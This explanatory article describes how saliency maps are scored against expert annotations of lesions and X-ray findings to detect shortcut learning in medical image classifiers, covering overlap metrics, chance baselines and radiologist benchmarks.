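# Comparing saliency maps with expert annotations to judge whether an image classifier can be trusted

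## Image classifiers, shortcuts and saliency maps

Comparing saliency maps with expert annotations is a way to check whether an image classifier bases its output on the right part of the picture. A saliency map gives each pixel or region a score that estimates how much it influenced the classifier's output. An annotation is the region an expert has marked as relevant to the label. Suppose a classifier labels a photographed mole as melanoma. If the highest scores fall on the mole that a dermatologist has outlined, the classifier seems to be using sensible evidence. If they fall on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, something is probably wrong. A doctor can make this comparison as well as an engineer can, because it doesn't require knowing how the classifier works.

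### What a classifier puts out

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and puts out a number for each label on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a long series of filters. Training adjusts the filters, over many labelled examples, until the outputs fit the labels. The series ends in a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

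$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Users tend to read the highest probability as the classifier's confidence, but a confidence of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is right 95% of the time. Only a comparison with known outcomes can establish whether it is, and confidence that matches accuracy at one hospital may not match it at another.

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a probability into a yes or no. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

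Developers usually compute such figures on images held back from training. A good result shows that the classifier works on new images from the same source, but not how it does so. Any feature that accompanies the label throughout the collection will help on the held-back images just as it did in training. A shortcut is a feature like this that isn't valid evidence for the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces shortcuts to two origins. Some correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, which lets a classifier label the bird from the background. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Ordinary training penalises only wrong labels, not reliance on the signature rather than the beak, so the classifier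 tends to learn whichever feature is easier.

### Two chest X-ray cases

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from the two institutions combined. In external validation, which uses images from a site that supplied no training data, it reached 0.815 on images from Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test, the network raised false alarms on 29% of the pneumonia-free images from the two training institutions and 77% of those from Indiana.

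The likely reason is that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, where the rate was about 34%, than in the NIH images, where it was about 1%. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of 0.861. Within each institution, where knowing the hospital is no help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other. Zech and colleagues then varied the imbalance. When pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the AUC was 0.739 on Mount Sinai and NIH images and 0.732 on Indiana images. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on Mount Sinai and NIH images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana images. This experiment is the best evidence in the paper that the network used the hospital's identity to predict pneumonia.

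The study is better known for a heatmap that highlights the small metal token technicians place in the corner of the X-ray field. Later authors have often misdescribed this heatmap. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) both describe the pneumonia network as though it had relied on the tokens. The heatmap came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, and which did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. That network didn't need the token either. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. A pneumonia classifier could have recognised the hospital from the tokens, but the heatmap doesn't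 show that this one did.

The evidence is more direct for COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several groups published classifiers that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt classifiers of this type. Following the published method, they trained them on 408 positive images collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore also separated positive from negative images. They call this near worst-case confounding. They also trained classifiers on a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain. Classifiers trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from that dataset, but only 0.70 to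 0.76 on images from the other.

DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm, none of which a radiologist would use to diagnose COVID-19. They next swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image and ran the classifier again. The estimated probability of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from roughly one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size, repeated a thousand times, almost never had so large an effect. They also warn against relying on external validation alone, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. If two hospitals both position sick patients differently from healthy ones, and in the same way, a classifier that uses positioning will perform well at both.

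### How to make a saliency map

Every method below takes a trained classifier, one image and one class, and returns a grid of scores for that image.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes one of the earliest saliency methods for deep networks, which uses gradients. It starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight gives the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S_c$ for class $c$. The weights of that function are the derivatives $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. The saliency map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The whole map takes one backward pass through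 the network to compute, and it is fine-grained and often speckled.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, also uses derivatives but takes them deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern and still preserves roughly where in the image the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class score depends on each feature map, averages that over the map's positions to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and adds the maps up:

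$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that raise the score for the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog, whereas plain gradient maps for the two classes look nearly the same. However, this method's maps are coarser than gradient maps. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches smoothly over the full image, so a small lesion may fill a single cell.

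Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability means the covered part mattered. In one of their photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face changed the prediction to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. The method is easy to understand but slow, because each position of the square requires running the classifier again. The results also depend on how the classifier responds to grey squares, which may never have appeared in its training images.

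LIME hides many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. They then generate a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and run the classifier on all of them. To the results they fit a small linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output $f$ from a list of ones and zeros, one entry per superpixel, for "present" or "greyed out". The fit minimises

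$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ its list of ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of superpixels keeps the result readable. What comes out is a handful of patches, each with a positive or negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues point out a blind spot: if a classifier calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches can express that.

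SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes over a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members here are the regions of the image, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, with some neutral filling for the others. The score of region $i$ is the change in output when that region joins, averaged over every order in which the $n$ regions could appear:

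$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for the neutral filling. The averaging matters when two regions carry the same evidence. If both lungs show disease and either is enough for a positive result, covering one barely changes the output, so occlusion would give both lungs a score near zero, while SHAP splits the credit between them. The number of sets doubles with each added region, so software works from a sample of them. DeGrave and colleagues made their COVID-19 maps with Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP that averages derivatives along paths from reference images to the image being explained.

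These methods can disagree about the same image, and how faithfully any of them reports what the classifier used is a matter of dispute.

### Annotations

Annotations come as boxes, segmentations or points. A box is a rectangle around the object or finding, which is quick to draw but bound to include some background. A segmentation follows the outline, and a point marks a single position, such as the centre of a nodule. A specialist normally annotates medical images and may start from an outline proposed by software. Paid crowd workers often annotate everyday photographs, and their boxes are used in place of an expert's. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) used boxes for photographs of dogs and vehicles, and segmentations for skin lesions.

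Annotations are much scarcer than labels. Software produced the labels for more than 100,000 NIH X-rays by searching the written radiology reports for mentions of disease, so nobody had to mark the images. An outline is also only a rough record of the expert's evidence. When a dermatologist traces a lesion, the trace records where the lesion is, but not which colours or edges within it suggested cancer, or whether the skin just outside it mattered too.

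### Trusting a model and trusting a prediction

An expert comparing a saliency map with an annotation may be deciding whether to use the model at all or whether to believe its output for the current patient. A clinic makes the first decision once and revisits it occasionally. Ribeiro and colleagues drew this distinction between trusting a model and trusting a single prediction. The answers can differ, because a sound model still makes mistakes and a bad one is often right.

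In their best-known experiment, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and ten of the students said they would trust it. After the students also saw the superpixels that LIME picked out, only three said they would trust it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

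Such evidence should give an expert warranted trust, meaning trust that follows the model's actual reliability. For a clinic deciding whether to adopt a model, reliability means performance on its own future patients; for a single prediction, it means the chance that the output is correct. The husky experiment is an incomplete test of warranted trust because the students saw only a bad classifier, and maps that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same drop. In a separate experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers. One scored 94.0% on held-back documents and 57.3% on newly collected web pages, and the other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers who saw which words had driven the predictions mostly picked the second, although choosing by accuracy on the held-back documents alone would have favored the first.

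People who compare saliency maps with annotations assume that the map marks the evidence the classifier used and the annotation marks the valid evidence. If the two match, they conclude that the model reasons soundly and deserves trust. Boggust and colleagues come close to stating this argument when they write that correct predictions with high overlap are correct "in ways that tightly align with human reasoning". A mismatch can affect trust just as much. A dermatologist who used their method on a melanoma classifier was ready to discard the classifier after seeing how often its saliency maps failed to match the annotations.

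The argument requires that the map be faithful, that the annotation contain the valid evidence, and that the classifier use the right feature inside the region. The map can't confirm the last of these because it shows only location. Even if all three hold, overlap with an expert's region doesn't by itself establish that the classifier can be trusted. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers object to a correlation on four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human wouldn't use it, or it does social harm. Overlap bears most directly on whether a human would use the correlation. A hospital choosing a classifier mainly needs to know whether it will work on new patients, and overlap helps with that only to the extent that classifiers which use the expert's region also work on new patients.

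## Scoring the overlap between a saliency map and an annotation

Doctors can compare saliency maps with annotations by eye, but this is slow over hundreds of cases, and two doctors may disagree about what counts as a match. Researchers therefore compute an overlap score, which is any number that measures how much the salient region and the annotation overlap. Software first stretches the map to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a saliency value and lies either inside or outside the annotation. Most scores then need one more step because a saliency map, unlike an annotation, has no edge.

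### Cutting the map

To mark out a region on the map, researchers choose a cut-off and call every pixel above it salient. Saliency values differ widely between images, so researchers usually rescale each map first, making its lowest value 0 and its highest 1. After rescaling, nearly every map has a salient region, even a map for a disease to which the classifier assigns a very low probability.

In Shared Interest, Boggust and colleagues set the cut-off for gradient maps at one standard deviation above the map's mean. This would keep about 16% of the pixels if the values followed a bell curve, but the share varies from map to map, as they intended. For LIME, they kept the five superpixels that most raised the predicted class's score. This always gives five patches, whether the classifier relied on two parts of the image or on twenty, but their total area can vary.

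Otsu's method, an older technique from image processing, looks for the cut-off that best separates the values into a low group and a high group. For each candidate $t$, let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of pixels below and above it, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the mean values of the two groups. The method tries every candidate and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\big(\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\big)^2$$

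This works well on a map with one bright patch against a dark background. A map that fades gradually has no natural break, but the method still returns a cut-off.

### Counting pixels

Write $S$ for the set of salient pixels, $G$ for the set of annotated pixels and $|\cdot|$ for the number of pixels in a set. Shared Interest uses three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|} \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}$$

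Intersection over union (IoU) is the strictest of the three scores, because it falls both when the salient region misses part of the annotation and when it extends outside it. Ground truth coverage measures only how much of the annotation is salient, and saliency coverage measures only how much of the salient region lies inside the annotation. If a classifier recognises dogs by their faces and the annotation covers the whole dog, saliency coverage will be high and ground truth coverage low.

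The hit rate needs no cut-off. It comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which calls the test the pointing game. For each of $N$ images, find the pixel $p_n$ where the map is highest and check whether it lies in the annotation $G_n$:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,p_n \in G_n\,]$$

A map that highlights the lesion and half the background as well still counts as a hit if its peak is on the lesion.

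Enrichment uses all the saliency values instead of a cut region. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, define it for a map $L$, a region $R$ and the whole image $\Omega$ as

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,\big/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}$$

Enrichment is the share of saliency inside the region divided by the share of the image that the region occupies, so a map with the same value everywhere has an enrichment of 1. The region here was the whole chest, but the formula works equally well for a lesion. Dividing by area corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. When the chest fills more of the picture, more of the saliency falls on it even if the classifier behaves the same way.

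For example, in an image of 100 by 100 pixels (10,000 pixels), a dermatologist outlines a lesion of 1,600 pixels. The thresholded saliency map has 2,000 salient pixels, and 1,200 of these fall inside the outline. Together the two regions cover 2,000 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,400 pixels.

- IoU is 1,200 / 2,400 = 0.50.
- Ground truth coverage is 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75.
- Saliency coverage is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60.
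- Enrichment is 0.60 / 0.16 = 3.75, if every salient pixel has equal weight and all others have none.

Some papers report variants of these scores. The Dice coefficient, $2|S \cap G| / (|S| + |G|)$, is 0.67 here. It ranks cases in the same order as IoU but is higher except at 0 and 1, so a Dice of 0.67 in one paper represents the same overlap as an IoU of 0.50 in another. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) divides the mean saliency inside the lesion by the mean saliency outside it. That ratio would be 7.9 for the same map, whereas the enrichment is 3.75.

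Changing the cut-off changes the scores even when the classifier, the map and the annotation stay the same. For example, a stricter cut-off might leave 800 salient pixels, with 640 (80%) on the lesion, while a looser one might leave 5,000, with 1,500 (30%) on the lesion.

| Cut-off | Salient pixels | Shared pixels | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 640 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
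| Middle | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Loosening the cut-off never lowers ground truth coverage but usually lowers saliency coverage, and IoU tends to peak at an intermediate cut-off. A result such as "coverage was 94%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader also knows the cut-off and which type of coverage was measured.

The choice of cut-off has misled researchers too. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) re-examined methods that locate objects with classifiers trained only on image labels. Several newer methods seemed to improve greatly on class activation mapping, the 2016 technique that Grad-CAM generalises. Some mainly spread the saliency over more of the object, which produces larger regions, and often higher scores, at a fixed cut-off. Choe and colleagues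 gave every method its own best cut-off and the same annotated images for tuning. The best newer method then beat class activation mapping by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over three datasets and three networks.

Their remedy needs the annotations to find the best cut-off. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that this overstates how well a method works when no annotations are available, and that automatic rules such as Otsu's understate it. An extreme case appears in *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models that match chest X-rays to written descriptions and searched for the best cut-off between 0 and 1. On a pneumonia dataset, two of the models have the same IoU, 11.97%, and the same Dice coefficient, 20.20%, though their hit rates are 7% and 13%. Most likely, the best cut-off for both was zero, which makes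 the whole image salient. The IoU is then the share of the image that the annotation occupies, and a search that includes zero can't produce an average below that share, however bad the map is.

The average score also depends on which images are included. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, averages IoU over correct detections, false alarms and missed findings. A false alarm has no annotation to overlap with, so it scores zero, and the average partly measures how often the classifier is wrong. Other researchers leave such images out.

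The best score depends on the question. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) rejects IoU for small patches of tissue because finding any part of a tumor is enough to call the patch tumorous. It instead measures how often the most salient pixels touch the tumor at all, averaged over cut-offs that keep at most the top 10% of pixels. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) measures the share of the most salient pixels inside the expert's regions, the share of all saliency inside them, and the share of annotated boxes that the map picks up. Saliency coverage and enrichment are the most direct scores for finding shortcuts, since they fall when the saliency lies on a ruler or a hospital tag. Low ground truth coverage, by contrast, may only mean that the classifier needs less of the lesion than the dermatologist outlined.

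### What chance would give

If the lesion in the example covered 6,000 pixels, with the same 2,000 salient pixels and 1,200 shared ones, saliency coverage would still be 0.60. But the lesion would then fill 60% of the image, so a map of 2,000 pixels chosen at random would also score 0.60 on average.

The same reasoning gives a chance level for every score. If the salient pixels are placed at random, the expected number of shared pixels is $|S||G|/|\Omega|$, which is 320 for the small lesion and 1,200 for the large one.

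| Score | Small lesion | Chance | Large lesion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ground truth coverage | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Saliency coverage | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enrichment | 3.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The chance level of the hit rate is the lesion's share of the image, which is 0.16 for the small lesion and 0.60 for the large one. Enrichment already corrects for chance, but its maximum also depends on lesion size. If all the saliency falls on the lesion, enrichment is 6.25 for the small lesion and 1.67 for the large one, so a dermatologist shouldn't use it to rank lesions of very different sizes.

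Published studies don't always supply a baseline. In *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*, Sebukpor, Odezuligbo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on more than 100,000 images of 26 tissue classes and reported 99.85% accuracy. They compared Grad-CAM maps with expert outlines and found a mean IoU of 0.08 (standard deviation 0.04), but gave no chance level. They call the result "partial but clinically relevant localization" and offer it as support for clinical trust, while attributing the misalignment to the coarseness of the maps.

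Without a chance baseline, an IoU of 0.08 is hard to interpret. If the salient region and the lesion each cover 15% of the image, random placement gives an IoU of about 0.08. If each covers 1%, random placement gives about 0.005, so 0.08 would be sixteen times better than chance, though still a poor match. The same score could also come from maps that cover every lesion completely but are twelve times too large. A clinician would draw a different conclusion in each case. On its own, the score neither shows that the classifier ignores the lesions nor gives a reason to trust the classifier.

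High scores also need a baseline. *Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, 2026) reports that the saliency maps of four classifiers for chest X-rays and mammograms agreed with radiologists' annotations by 88% to 97%. The score is the share of pixels on which map and annotation agree, including pixels in neither region. In the small-lesion example, 1,200 pixels are in both regions and 7,600 in neither, so agreement is 88%, while IoU is 0.50. A blank map would score 84%, or 98% if the lesion filled 2% of the image. Zhu and colleagues also averaged over test sets that include healthy patients, whose images have nothing to annotate, so a blank map would score 100% on them. They conclude that the attention of vision transformers, a newer type of network, is "not misplaced", because these scored higher than convolutional networks. However, the difference could equally come from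 maps with fewer salient pixels.

Even the area formula can give the wrong chance level, because it assumes that an uninformative map spreads its saliency evenly. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a heart ultrasound study, points out that real maps have a structure that comes from the network's design, such as a coarse grid, whatever the image contains. The study therefore measures chance by generating random maps on the same grid, then cutting and scoring them in the same way as the real maps. The average saliency coverage of these random maps was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose heart chamber fills less of the grid. Anyone comparing the two groups' raw scores would mistake this difference for a difference between the models.

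### Lesions in the middle of the picture

Random maps are still too easy to beat when the annotated regions tend to lie in the same part of the image. People who photograph a mole usually put it near the middle. If a saliency map is also strongest near the middle, it will overlap the annotation even if it has nothing to do with the mole.

A fixed central square of 2,000 pixels, used as the "salient region" for every photograph, can score well without any classifier. If the 1,600-pixel lesion is a 40 by 40 pixel square in the exact centre of the image, the central square covers all of it, giving an IoU of 0.80, ground truth coverage of 1.00, saliency coverage of 0.80 and enrichment of 5.0. All four are better than the scores of the map in the worked example. Dividing by area doesn't correct for this, because the match comes from the lesion's position rather than its size.

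The pointing-game study included this baseline. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image gave a hit rate of 69.5%. The saliency methods mostly scored between 73% and 85%, but one method, applied to one network, scored 68.1%, slightly below the baseline. On a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and objects of another kind are present, pointing at the centre scored 42.6%. On a second collection with more crowded scenes, it scored 27.7%. A hit rate of 70% would therefore be barely above the baseline on the first collection but far above it on the second.

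Choe and colleagues found a similar result with boxes. They placed a round blob in the middle of every image and counted how often the resulting box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the blob's box met this threshold on 52.5% of images, compared with 63.5% for class activation mapping. On photographs of birds, the figures were 59.7% and 68.8%. A method that ignores the content of the image can therefore achieve most of class activation mapping's apparent success at finding the object.

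For skin lesions, *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) reports a hit rate of 98.27% (510 of 519 images) and takes this as evidence that the network attends to lesions rather than to hair, gel or ruler marks. The misses were mostly very small lesions. The network was trained to outline lesions, not to diagnose them, so a high score is unsurprising. If most of the lesions are large and central, a fixed point at the center of each image would also hit most of them. Only the difference between the two hit rates would support the paper's claim.

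A method can get a good overlap score on some skin images without any knowledge of melanoma. *CAMEO* (2026) uses saliency maps to separate lesions from the surrounding skin, and its saliency regions had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.570 against the true outlines. Applying Otsu's method to the photographs themselves, which amounts to marking the dark pixels, gave a higher IoU than the saliency regions did. This works because most lesions in that collection are darker than the light skin around them. It fails on pale lesions, on photographs with dark corners and often on darker skin.

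A dermatologist could get a sensible baseline for their own images by scoring each saliency map against the annotation of a different, randomly chosen patient. This keeps the typical size and position of the lesions and the typical shape of the maps, and changes only which annotation each map is paired with. If the scores are barely lower than with the correct pairs, the maps carry little information about where each patient's lesion is.

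Overlap with annotations is also a poor basis for choosing a saliency method. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) introduces a map called PACE that matched radiologists' boxes better than class activation maps did when a loose match was enough. The study also used occlusion to measure how much each part of the X-ray affected the classifier's score. On all three network designs, PACE agreed less with these measurements than the class activation map did. A person checking for shortcuts needs the map that more faithfully shows what affects the classifier's score, which in this study was the class activation map.

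### Radiologists as a yardstick

Baselines show how low a meaningless map would score, so a separate reference is needed for how high a good map could score. An IoU of 1 is unrealistic, because two experts who outline the same finding won't draw the same line. In October 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published the first human benchmark for saliency maps that covered many findings on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises the study for general readers.

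The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to serve as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Saporta and colleagues scored the second group of radiologists and the saliency maps against the reference. They tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, and used Otsu's method to threshold the maps. For the main comparison they used only images with both a salient region and a reference outline, so that a missed diagnosis didn't count against the map. The annotations are called CheXlocalize, and many later studies use them, including the one by Luo and colleagues.

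Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but it did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4% lower, both in relative terms. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on IoU and 65.9% on hit rate. Choosing the cut-off to maximise IoU on separate images, instead of using Otsu's method, did not significantly change the comparison. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues still found a gap on CheXlocalize images, with Grad-CAM hit rates of 0.575 and 0.381 for two classifiers, against 0.888 for the radiologists.

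A classifier can be very accurate and still have a poor overlap score. For support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, the classifier's AUC of 0.969 was among the highest of the ten findings, but its IoU of 0.163 and hit rate of 0.355 were among the lowest. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be part of the reason. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is more than 140 pixels across, far wider than a catheter.

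Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). For consolidation, its score was 128.1% higher. Because IoU can't exceed 1, the radiologists' score must have been below about 0.44. The result probably reflects how little radiologists agree on where a consolidation ends, more than any special skill of Grad-CAM. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which the radiologists scored best, their IoU was only 0.720. On hit rate, which doesn't depend on the edges, Grad-CAM didn't significantly beat the radiologists on any finding. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, since two radiologists may identify the same abnormality but draw different borders around it.

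They also examined which findings the maps located badly. For each finding, they rescaled size and shape to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to the IoU of the Grad-CAM maps. On the fitted line, IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest example than for the smallest, 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the most compact, and 0.256 lower for the least rectangular outline than for the most rectangular. The number of separate patches had no clear effect. The radiologist who reviewed the maps with them saw the same pattern. The salient regions were usually much too large, ignored anatomical borders and merged separate patches into one.

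Larger regions overlap more by chance, which explains some of the size effect. But chance affects the radiologists' outlines too, and the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists still widened for small and irregular findings, so the maps are also worse at locating small lesions. In dermatology, a low IoU on a 3-millimetre mole is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the same IoU on a lesion that fills a third of the photograph.

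Saporta and colleagues also found that IoU rose with the classifier's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that saliency maps may be safer to use when the classifier makes a confident positive prediction. However, for this analysis they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a chosen threshold, which set the IoU to zero, so some of the correlation comes from the scoring rule.

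## Sorting cases by overlap, and the dermatologist who rejected a melanoma model

An overlap score shows where the saliency fell, but not whether the prediction was correct. Shared Interest uses both to sort images into eight patterns, so an expert can look at similar cases together instead of scrolling through hundreds in no particular order. Boggust and colleagues tried it with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes on a melanoma classifier's cases and decided to discard the classifier.

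### The eight patterns

Each pattern combines one of four score profiles with a correct or incorrect prediction. The profiles are high IoU, low IoU, and two in which one coverage score is high and the other is low. The names and score profiles below come from Boggust and colleagues, and the last column suggests what an expert should ask next.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | What it may mean | What to ask next |
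|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | The classifier used roughly the region the expert marked | Which feature inside the region mattered? |
| Sufficient subset | Correct | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Part of the region was enough | Does the unused part contain important evidence? |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | Something outside the annotation predicts the label | What is it, and will it accompany the label in new patients? |
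| Context dependent | Correct | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | The classifier used the region and its surroundings | Are the surroundings valid evidence? |
| Confuser | Incorrect | High IoU | The case is ambiguous, or its label is wrong | Would another expert agree with the label? |
| Insufficient subset | Incorrect | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | The classifier used too little of the region | What does the rest of the region show? |
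| Distractor | Incorrect | Low IoU | Something outside the annotation misled the classifier | Does the same thing appear in other errors? |
| Context confusion | Incorrect | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | The surroundings outweighed the region | Does the prediction change if the surroundings are hidden? |

In everyday photographs, the classifier recognised a tractor mainly from its tyre (sufficient subset), a snowmobile from a helmet (sufficient context), and a streetcar from the vehicle and the tracks (context dependent). Some of the errors were problems with the labels. For one photograph labelled "moped", the classifier used the right region and predicted "motor scooter" (confuser). For another, it predicted "church" because there was a church in the background (distractor).

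Sufficient context deserves the most attention because accuracy can't expose it. The four incorrect patterns already show up in the error count, and the overlap scores only help to explain them. A sufficient-context case raises accuracy like any other correct answer, even if the classifier called a benign mole benign because of a sticker beside it. That shortcut fails when a sticker appears beside a melanoma, which may first happen in a clinic. Low overlap doesn't prove that the classifier uses such a shortcut, since the surroundings may contain valid evidence, but the expert can use it to choose which correct predictions to check first.

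The patterns are less distinct than the table suggests, because the three scores depend on one another:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{ground truth coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{saliency coverage}} - 1$$

If saliency coverage is 0.90 and ground truth coverage is 0.20, IoU is only about 0.20. A correct prediction with these scores counts as sufficient subset, but its low IoU means it also counts as sufficient context, even though nearly all the saliency lies inside the annotation. An expert looking for shortcuts should therefore select cases where both saliency coverage and IoU are low.

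Boggust and colleagues set no fixed values for "high" and "low". They advise choosing cutoffs from the distribution of scores, because scores shift with the saliency method and the rule for thresholding the map. This is sensible for sorting, but it makes counts hard to interpret. If an expert calls the lowest quarter of IoU scores "low", then a quarter of the images will have low IoU however good the classifier is.

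### Thirty minutes with a melanoma classifier

The skin-lesion images came from the 2016 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Each image had a label, malignant or benign, and an outline of the lesion, which served as the annotation. Boggust and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, from scratch for four passes through the training images. Its balanced accuracy on the validation images was 0.822. This is the average of the share of malignant images and the share of benign images that it classified correctly, so a classifier that called everything benign would score 0.5. They made the saliency maps with LIME, using 1,000 altered copies of each image and a salient region of five superpixels.

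The dermatologist wanted to know whether the classifier could be trusted to assist with diagnosis. The screen showed each lesion with its outline in yellow and the salient superpixels in orange, next to the label, the prediction and the three scores. The researchers showed examples of each pattern and asked open questions, such as how the dermatologist now felt about the model. The dermatologist decided what to look at more closely.

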